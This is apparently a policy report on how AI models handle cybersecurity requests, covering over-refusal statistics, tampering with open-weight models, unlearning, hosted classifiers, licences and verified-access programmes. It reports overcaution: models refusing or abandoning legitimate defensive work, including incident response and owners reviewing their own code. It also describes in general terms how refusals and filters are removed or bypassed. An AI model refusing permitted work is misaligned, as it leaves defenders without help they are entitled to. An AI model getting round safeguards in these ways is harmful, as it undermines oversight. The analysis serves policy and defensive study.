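Refusal training caused little of the closed models' over-refusal. Of their 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model, and only 28 came from the models themselves. The models might have declined more often without the filters, which usually acted first. The results are therefore poor evidence of how well training alone could distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, and a developer that publishes weights can't count on those filters.

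A refusal can also come too late. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes worked on a task for a long time before the request was refused, and in 12 cases the workspace already contained working attack code. A test that counts only refusals would record these cases as successes for the safeguards.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether stating a purpose, such as a university assignment or a security test for a client, helps. Three of the five models behaved much the same with or without a stated purpose. Opus 5.5 became less useful to honest defenders, answering 37.0% to 50.7% of safe requests, depending on the purpose, instead of 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra became more useful to attackers, refusing 20.8% to 50.6% of risky requests instead of 54.5%. This test covered only 50 tasks, but the result for Opus 5.5 fits what Campbell and colleagues found with older models.

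Neither dataset gives a refusal rate for cryptography, because none of the eight task categories in the competition data covers encryption and CyberDualEval does not report encryption tasks separately. Developers therefore have little evidence of how often a model refuses to review an encryption routine. Anthropic's decision to block all customers from using Claude to break encryption makes this gap more important, because cryptographers test a scheme by trying to break it.

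### Why most refusals can hit legitimate users

Even a model with a low false refusal rate can refuse many more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, 1% of which are malicious, and refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It would refuse 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
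| Declined | 95 | 495 |
| Answered | 5 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Of the 590 refusals, 495 hit legitimate users, which is 84%. In general, if m is the malicious share of requests, d the share of malicious requests declined and f the false refusal rate, then

share of refusals that hit legitimate users = f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + dm).

This happens because harmful requests are rare, just as a strict data filter discards so much harmless text because harmful text is rare. To bring the share down to half, the developer would have to cut the false refusal rate from 5% to just under 1%. At the 12.2% rate that Campbell and colleagues measured, the share would be 93%.

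When 84% of the requests a model declines are legitimate, it declines about five legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. The policy is still worthwhile if answering a malicious request does more than about five times as much harm as declining a legitimate one. Providing a working exploit for hospital equipment easily meets that condition. Explaining a published flaw probably doesn't, because an attacker can read about it elsewhere. A developer should therefore set the refusal threshold separately for different kinds of request, and accept many false refusals only where answering a malicious request could do great damage.

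The calculation also assumes that attackers give up when the model declines, but some will remove the refusals from an open-weight model. If the people behind 80 of the 100 malicious requests did so, the model would stop only 19. It would still decline 495 legitimate requests, unless the people making them removed the refusals too. That is about 26 legitimate requests declined for each malicious one stopped.

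### The investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face ran into refusals in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) had reduced those models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full ability to attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's own response to an intrusion. Its security team wanted AI models to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a record of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models on commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and code. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With AI, it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company.

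Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the blocked models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face wrote in a later technical report that these models "refused a large part of that work".

Refusals clearly hindered the responders, but how much harm this did is less clear. The disclosure does not estimate the time lost or attribute any further damage to the refusals. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, which gives it a reason to draw attention to their advantages, but it explicitly says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. It recommends that defenders choose and check in advance a model they can run themselves.

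Other practitioners report similar problems. In SC Media, Krell of the security company Suzu Labs describes staying on the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. The title of Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) refers to the disadvantage that restrictive models create for security teams during an incident. Bianco writes for Cisco, which sells incident response services and publishes its own security models. These accounts confirm that the problem occurs outside test collections, but they don't show how common it is.

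### Do defenders need models that can attack?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need AI agents that can carry out attacks, not just models that answer questions about them. They write that a shortage of skilled people has so far limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to crude automated attacks on many. AI agents make each attempt so cheap that attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. Data filtering, refusals and output filters don't stop attackers who control a model's weights or build their own model. They therefore recommend that defenders use attacking agents on their own systems first, to learn which flaws an intruder could actually exploit.

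Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A model that explains a flaw but always refuses to demonstrate it leaves this check undone.

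The argument depends more on the assumption that attackers will get these abilities anyway. Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable tools, and reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money. The precedent is reasonable, but it doesn't show how soon attackers will catch up, and a refusal that delays them by a few months can still give defenders time to make repairs.

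Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe*, reaches a more permissive conclusion. Saxe, who helped create CyberSecEval, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where providers can watch and block them. Saxe would therefore make strong security abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse, and also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Saxe points out that AI had so far mostly improved existing methods of attack and had not caused a crisis, but was writing on 1 July 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the wave of critical flaws in October.

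Zhuo and colleagues want developers to release attacking agents in stages, according to how capable they are, and to confine them to audited cyber ranges without open internet access. The public would get separate agents, trained on what the attacking agents discover, that only detect, explain and repair flaws. So despite its title, their paper is a poor argument for publishing the weights of a model that is good at attacks. The public agents may be hard to keep purely defensive, given that Claude Mythos Preview became better at attack and repair together.

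One reply to the argument is that providers can give defenders these abilities without giving them to everyone, by basing access on identity. Linder and colleagues suggest several levels of access, from anonymous users to fully verified ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes of this kind. InternetUA reports that OpenAI lets verified specialists look for flaws, analyse malware and check fixes, and requires further approval for riskier work such as developing exploits. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in.

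These programmes work best for teams that enrol before an emergency, and they do not end over-refusal. Verified users told InternetUA that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Some teams also have reason to avoid any outside service. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, says its staff look for flaws and develop exploits on local systems to keep the material under their control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and an early leak would let criminals use it before it is fixed.

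Identity checks cannot change how a downloaded model behaves, so its developer must choose one set of refusals for both hospitals and intruders. The most defensible choice is to answer requests to explain flaws, repair code and review encryption, and to refuse only work that comes close to a finished attack. An experiment by Saebo and colleagues gives this approach some support. They gave two open-weight models proofs of concept and asked for working exploits. Proofs of concept in the riskier half of the study's risk scale made the work noticeably easier. With the most dangerous kind, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from scratch.

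## How built-in safeguards hold up once the weights are public

Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it a missing skill, because the ability to do the refused task is still in the weights. Researchers call changes that disable a published model's safeguards "tampering", and they have repeatedly found that it removes refusals. But several leading open-weight models refuse few security requests even before tampering, so a developer also has to find out how much attack skill someone could add to its model.

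### Refusals after tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Five were versions of Llama that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, led the work.

The team changed the models in nine ways, from further training on harmless data to deliberate attempts to remove refusals. It sent each changed model a set of harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. The team counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

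Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of change. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Some of these models were not very safe to start with. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any changes.

The condition about general ability makes these results more meaningful. When the researchers dropped it, some models agreed to almost anything but lost much of their competence. In one case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. That model would look very harmful on a test of refusals but be little use to an attacker.

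Larger models were no safer. The researchers made a few of the same changes to models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, which reached harm scores of up to 0.88 and 0.93 respectively. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the larger one, so the result may not carry over exactly. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models are demanding to run and retrain.

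Hossain and colleagues report one score for harmful requests in general and no separate result for cyberattacks. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which announced the findings, mentions disinformation, email scams and instructions for making hazardous chemicals. The score also doesn't measure whether an answer would work, so a convincing description of an attack that fails could still score highly. The study therefore shows that people can remove refusals from models of this size, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the changed models would be if an intruder used them.

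Many people will never need to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models are versions trained specifically to disable safeguards. A 2026 pilot test of terrorism-related requests included two such versions among its 27 models. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, whereas full refusals made up 57% of the answers across all 27 models. The pilot covered help with weapons, planning and concealment, and gave no separate figure for cyberattacks. Two models are also too few to show how well such versions usually work.

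Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of the direct requests. Once the researchers had bypassed its refusals, without retraining the model, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

The 0.3% figure seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model refused none of the tasks on its cyber ranges. The results probably differ because Struppek and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, while AISI gave the model technical work inside a simulated network. If so, the model mostly refuses people who say they want to do harm. A capable intruder would have little reason to say so, and may never meet a refusal that needs removing.

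### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers often report how many harmful requests a new model declines. For an open-weight model, this figure describes only the published version, which an attacker can modify. A worst-case test measures a version that the developer has modified for harmful use. The UK AI Security Institute calls such testing a crucial step for open-weight releases.

The best-documented example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which it published with the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million,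 but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

One biology result shows why modified versions also need to be tested. The published gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while a modified version scored higher than human experts. Testing only the published model would have given a perfect safety result without measuring what the model knew.

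The cybersecurity result was very different. The researchers used two kinds of test:

- capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, at high school, university and professional level
- five cyber ranges, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty

Training on security exercises raised the score on the professional challenges by so little that it could have been chance. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. On the ranges, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

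Removing refusals could not have helped, because the original gpt-oss never refused any of the security tests. Web access hardly helped either. The modified model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that some extra security training made little difference.

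The researchers also tried several other ways to raise the model's score, but none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising for an attacker. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts because nobody is watching, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before then.

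OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model. On the company's scale of dangerous capability, "High" means, roughly, that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 supported this conclusion, because OpenAI had also placed o3 below High.

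Wallace and colleagues also looked at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and found that it added little risk. They did not modify those three, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. For cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. The test could therefore show that gpt-oss fell short of o3, but not whether it was better at attacks than the open-weight models people could already download.

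OpenAI's training data was also fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was basic, and other researchers have had better results by letting a model divide a long attack among several helpers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge all of this. In a version for a 2026 conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) write that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" was limited, and no longer write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The new wording is closer to what the same experiment can support.

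The capability levels in this study are out of date. In August 2025 the best models OpenAI tested could not complete an easy cyber range without hints, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since completed ranges with defences in place. gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, which is where newer open-weight models have improved most. Its results therefore don't show that these newer models would perform as poorly or gain as little from security training.

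Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level, so developers should assess absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Did other developers publish such a test?

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a test of tampering. None of the ten developers mentioned training its model to resist tampering, although six mentioned filtering harmful data.

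Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests that it did not publish. Their survey also stops in October 2025, before the releases that matter most for cyberattacks, and the published evidence on those releases is patchy.

Apertus 1.5's developers gave outside testers versions of the model without refusals, but this was only half of a worst-case test because nobody trained those versions further for attacks.

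Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version, but Maier's fairly detailed summary of the company's account mentions no test of a version trained further for attacks. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks, which gives only a rough idea of how much skill such training could restore. Moonshot trained the unfiltered version on ordinary data and was not trying to produce the best possible attacker, so a determined group might do better.

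AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro come closer to a worst case than they would for a model that refuses a lot, because K3.1 Pro didn't refuse. But the tests don't show how much the model would improve if it were trained on cyberattacks. The gain could be small, as it was for gpt-oss, or it could be enough for the model to succeed regularly on a defended range, where it now succeeds occasionally.

Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 did not mention tampering tests. The company has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which says that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious limits on capability. A customer or regulator could reasonably ask Z.AI for a worst-case result with its next model.

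Only some developers can fairly cite cost as a reason for not testing the effect of further training. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which a small university team could not match. But a company that can afford to train a model with trillions of parameters can also afford to spend a small fraction of that amount on modifying it. A smaller developer can at least give outside testers a version without refusals, as the Apertus team did, and should then say plainly that nobody has tested the effect of further training.

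### Unlearning

Some developers and researchers have tried to make safeguards last by changing the finished model more deeply. One approach is unlearning, further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep everything else. It appeals to developers who discover a dangerous skill late, because retraining a large model from scratch would cost far more.

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may still hold the knowledge in its weights. To test this, researchers can retrain the model on some of the facts it should have lost and then ask about others. If it answers those correctly, they must still have been in the weights, because the retraining did not include them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation of this kind by Deeb and Roger, which recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading unlearning methods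 were supposed to have removed.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods for security uses, describes an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues in which a very small amount of further training, on material unrelated to the hazardous subject, restored most of the abilities that one method had suppressed. They concluded that existing methods mainly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does. A user can therefore recover the skill without teaching it to the model again, which removes the main advantage that unlearning was supposed to have over refusals.

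The survey also reports that a model trained to forget a subject can learn to perform badly when that subject's vocabulary appears, even in a harmless request. This side effect would be especially troublesome in security, because ordinary programming is full of security vocabulary. A maintainer who asks about a missing length check on a photo caption might get a poor answer, which could be worse than an open refusal because the maintainer would not know to look elsewhere.

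Unlearning may still work, and newer methods, including the one in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, aim to make it harder to reverse. But each earlier method looked effective until someone tried to undo it, and tests of selective removal on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills give no reason to expect that hacking skills will be easier to remove. Filtering the pretraining data has so far lasted longer than unlearning.

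### Training against tampering

In tamper-resistant training, the developer expects people to try to change the model and trains it so that the safeguards survive. Many methods simulate tampering during training and adjust the model until the simulated attempts fail.

According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but in other researchers' tests the best methods have lasted for only several hundred. Part of the reason is that a method can work well against the kind of tampering its inventors simulated and fail against another kind, or even against the same kind with different settings.

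In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models trained to withstand harmful retraining, using simpler, well-known methods that work without any retraining. On three general collections of harmful requests, the success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Their main result does not single out cyberattacks. They also propose an improved form of training, which other researchers will need to test as thoroughly as Kuo and colleagues tested the earlier ones.

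Hossain and colleagues compared several defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows the two that did best. CRL disrupts how a model processes harmful content, and TAR simulates tampering during training.

| Version | Highest harm score after tampering | General knowledge score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | about 0.76 | about 0.18 |

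CRL left the model's general ability intact but hardly protected it against deliberate tampering. TAR gave some protection, but the model lost more than half of its knowledge score. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Neither a security team nor an attacker would want this version of the model, so it is hard to say how much of the apparent protection is a loss of ability.

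The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves. None withstood the full range of tampering. Two reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the same as guessing, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. Four others preserved more ability but left the average harm score within 0.04 of an undefended model's on two of the three models.

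Some defences helped against weaker tampering, which involved little retraining and little harmful material. Several of the inventors had designed their methods for this threat, so the researchers tested it too, adjusting the defences to suit it. One defence cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and another cut that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. The same adjusted defences failed against stronger tampering, with harm scores of at least 0.82.

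The computing costs are harder to estimate than the loss of ability. Simulating tampering adds work to every round of training, so it needs more computing than ordinary refusal training on the same examples, though far less than pretraining. A developer also has to search for settings that suit its own model, since the default settings usually reduce ability more than adjusted ones do. Even if a defence works as advertised, removing it may take little time or money. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A step count therefore makes a defence sound stronger than it is, and a developer that reports one should also report the time and money it represents.

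Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing. Even a perfect result would leave a large gap in a coding model's safeguards, because tamper-resistant refusals don't protect against requests the developer never trained the model to refuse.

### What a removable refusal is still worth

Refusals in an open-weight model may still prevent some misuse, because the evidence does not show that everyone who wants to misuse the model removes them.

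Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all of the direct requests from Struppek and colleagues, so someone who asks on impulse and knows nothing about modified models would probably get no help. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company or as part of a product cannot change its weights, so the refusals stay in place unless the company has removed them. Hosting does not block every bypass, however, since the one used on K3.1 Pro needed no retraining. Hosting companies can also add their own filters.

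The ready-made versions are the main evidence on the other side, because downloading one takes very little skill. Criminals have also already used modified open-weight models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Image models are much smaller and easier to run than the best coding models, so the same pattern may take longer to appear in cybercrime, if it appears at all.

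None of these studies counted how many people give up when a model refuses. That share decides how much a refusal is worth, and it is possible to work out how much depends on it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of security requests are malicious and the model declines 95% of those. Let r be the share of malicious users who get around the refusals, and f the false refusal rate. If legitimate users leave the refusals in place, then

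legitimate requests declined for each malicious one stopped = 0.99f / (0.01 × 0.95 × (1 − r)).

| Malicious users who get around refusals | False refusal rate of 5% | False refusal rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 26 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 104 | 10 |

At a false refusal rate of 5%, refusals burden defenders heavily relative to the harm they prevent once most attackers can avoid them. At 0.5%, they may be worth keeping even if 95% of attackers get around them, provided the requests they stop are dangerous enough. A developer that expects people to remove its refusals therefore has a further reason to keep them narrow. The attackers whom refusals still stop will mostly be the least skilled, so each refusal may also prevent less harm than the table indicates.

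Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary further training on harmless data raised the models' harm scores with little loss of general ability. A utility company that trains a published model on its own control-system code could therefore end up with one that refuses less than the original. The company should repeat its safety tests after the training, because the developer's published results no longer apply to the model it is running. Accidental damage is also closer to the weak form of tampering that the adjusted defences resisted. Developers may find tamper-resistant training more useful for protecting honest customers from such accidents than for stopping attackers, as long as it does not reduce the model's ability too much.

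## Licences, access checks and filters outside the model

Developers also use controls outside the model, such as filters, identity checks and licence terms. Most of these work only while the developer, or a company under contract to it, runs the model.

### Filters and monitoring on a hosted service

A hosted service can check the text going into and coming out of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation as it happens. If a classifier detects possible attack work, it blocks the answer and the service sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

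In a companion post, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
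| Benign | Repairing known flaws, reading logs, working out what malware does | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

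The filter still had a gap when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating the flaw. After this report, export controls made Anthropic switch the model off. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July.

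The improved filter took effect for every Fable 5 user at once, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Its benefit was probably small, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

Some false alarms occur because a filter checks more than the user's question. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) cites Anthropic's explanation that its classifiers also examine files, web results and material from connected services. A harmless question about a log full of attack commands can therefore trigger a block, as Hugging Face's investigators found. Other false alarms are harder to explain. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a question about new settings in git, a tool for tracking changes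 to code.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data for Fable 5 showed that the filter intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes customers who never do security work, so a security team should expect a higher rate. The figure also probably predates the stricter classifier.

Providers also monitor accounts over time, which can catch attacks split across several requests that a filter on single requests misses. Monitoring covers every account, but it may detect abuse only after the harm is done, and a banned user can try to return under another name. It also requires the provider to store customers' conversations.

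### Why the filter is missing from a private copy

On a hosted service, the provider runs a filter that checks each request and can block it before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate program and not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

A developer can publish a filter model beside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think such tools can be very valuable. But they call these tools "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model, so they leave filters out of their list of technical safeguards with a distinct role in open-weight releases.

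The main users of a published filter are companies that offer the model to others. The filter needs extra computing power for each request and raises some false alarms. A security team that chose a private model because hosted filters kept interrupting its work has little reason to install a filter itself.

Publishing a filter also lets attackers study it in private. If the developer uses the same filter on its own service, attackers can look for weaknesses in the published copy without risking an account. A developer that publishes a filter should therefore use a different one on its own service.

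### Gated downloads

A gated download requires people to identify themselves, accept conditions or wait for approval before they receive the weights. Apertus users must accept a usage policy, and Cisco reviews each request for Antares by hand. Accepting a policy will not stop someone who intends to break it, though it may give the developer a name to pass to investigators. Manual review lets the developer turn away applicants whose identity or reasons look doubtful.

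Manual review of access requests is practical for a small specialised model but expensive for a popular one. If one in ten of gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads came from a new applicant and each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need about 150 full-time reviewers. Legitimate users would also have to wait, which is a problem for a team that needs a model during an intrusion.

An access check no longer limits who can get a model once an approved user shares the weights. Antares-350M is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so an approved user can legally publish a copy with no access check. A developer that wants to keep access restricted needs a licence that forbids redistribution, though even that will not stop someone who ignores the licence.

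### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

Moonshot did not put a gate on Kimi K3. As the newsletter Interconnected noted when the weights appeared, anyone with enough computing power could download and run the model without dealing with the company. Users still have to follow the licence, in which Moonshot AI lets anyone use, change, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model, subject to these main conditions:

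- Users must comply with applicable laws and keep the copyright notice on copies.
- A company that gives others direct access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

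The last two conditions do not apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

These conditions are almost entirely commercial. Only the requirement to obey the law relates to misuse, and it adds little, because breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries. The licence does not specifically prohibit malware or exploits. A criminal group that runs K3 on its own machines would breach the requirement to obey the law, but Moonshot would have no way of knowing.

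Moonshot has tightened its commercial terms. In July 2025, its main addition to the standard permissive licence for Kimi K2 was a requirement to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The separate agreement for large hosts came with K3.

The licence does not require hosting companies to filter requests, check identities, keep records or report abuse. A host below the revenue threshold does not need to contact Moonshot. The separate agreement for larger hosts could contain safety duties, but the licence does not mention any.

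That agreement would be a good place to require filters and abuse reports. The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people will use the model through a host. The threshold counts a host's total revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, and Interconnected estimates that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. Moonshot could therefore impose these conditions on most large hosts, which have a business to lose if they break a contract. But the filters would cause more false alarms for the hosts' customers, and the hosts might switch to a competing model with fewer conditions. Small hosts and people who run their own copy on a rented server would not be covered.

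### Removing harmful copies

A site that hosts models can disable a harmful copy after a complaint, though this does not affect the copies that people already have.

A hosting site can remove a malicious upload quickly and still be too late to prevent harm. In 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool, containing malware, to Hugging Face. The site disabled it soon after researchers warned about it, but it had been available for about 18 hours, and anyone who ran it could already have had their passwords stolen.

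That was an easy case to judge, because the upload attacked its own users. A copy of K3 with its refusals trained away may contain no malicious code, and safety researchers need such copies for testing. The licence allows people to modify K3 and pass it on, so it gives Moonshot little basis for demanding removal. The site would have to write its own rule and pay people to apply it, and a rule broad enough to remove most of these copies would also remove useful research material. As Casper and colleagues point out, open-weight models also often go through several rounds of modification in different countries, so it is hard to establish who is responsible for a harmful version.

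### Fuller access for verified professionals

Developers of closed models can block a task for the public and still allow it for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that its generally available models block most security work. OpenAI started its own programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it was relying less on restricting its models and more on verifying their users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

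The table shows both programmes in late 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on the help pages for OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Daybreak Blue: similar work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| Higher levels | Red Team Access: exploits and authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access: tests of systems such as power grids | Daybreak Red: advanced authorised tests and research. GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
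| Open to individuals | Basic level only | Basic level only |
| Checks on individuals | Photo identity document, sometimes a live selfie | Identity check, minimum age of 18, physical security key |
| Work for outside customers | With separate approval | Not allowed, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant with the US government. The direct price for an individual is modest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both require a paid subscription, and OpenAI users also need the security key.

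Independent researchers can't apply in either programme for the level that covers writing exploits, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for users approved only for Blue. Small or new companies can also struggle to qualify. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security, and it can show recent work. It also needs background checks and control over its staff's devices.

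Location can rule people out as well. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic says it may turn an organisation away because of the local legal environment, or the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities to other uses or could force the organisation to give up its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital in an excluded country still has to defend itself, and a downloaded model may be its best option.

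LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for access without the usual filters. Anthropic keeps participants' data, with limited exemptions, and by default requires automatic warnings to be open to human review. OpenAI also keeps approved users' data by default. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, considers this a delicate decision for companies, because a security analysis describes the weaknesses of their own products. Anthropic is preparing an option for eligible organisations to keep the data in cloud storage they control.

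Both companies acknowledge that verified users may still be blocked during permitted work. OpenAI also removed access from Blue users affected by a technical fault in its verification process. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Many complaints come from people who had not joined a programme and did not expect to need one. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of his team's own open-source software. Ng writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) that one stopped early and the other tried to hand the work over to a weaker model, so the team finished with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Cornelißen reports a similar case from November, in which Claude stopped reviewing a developer's own project after finding one flaw that took a single line to fix. The developer finished the review with GLM-5.3, hosted in the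 European Union.

Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on one's own systems, but a filter cannot determine who owns the code. In October, the company still listed finding flaws in one's own source code as a task that needed no approval. Its current guidance mentions reviewing code, repairing known problems and sorting alerts, so it is less clear whether someone looking for new flaws needs approval.

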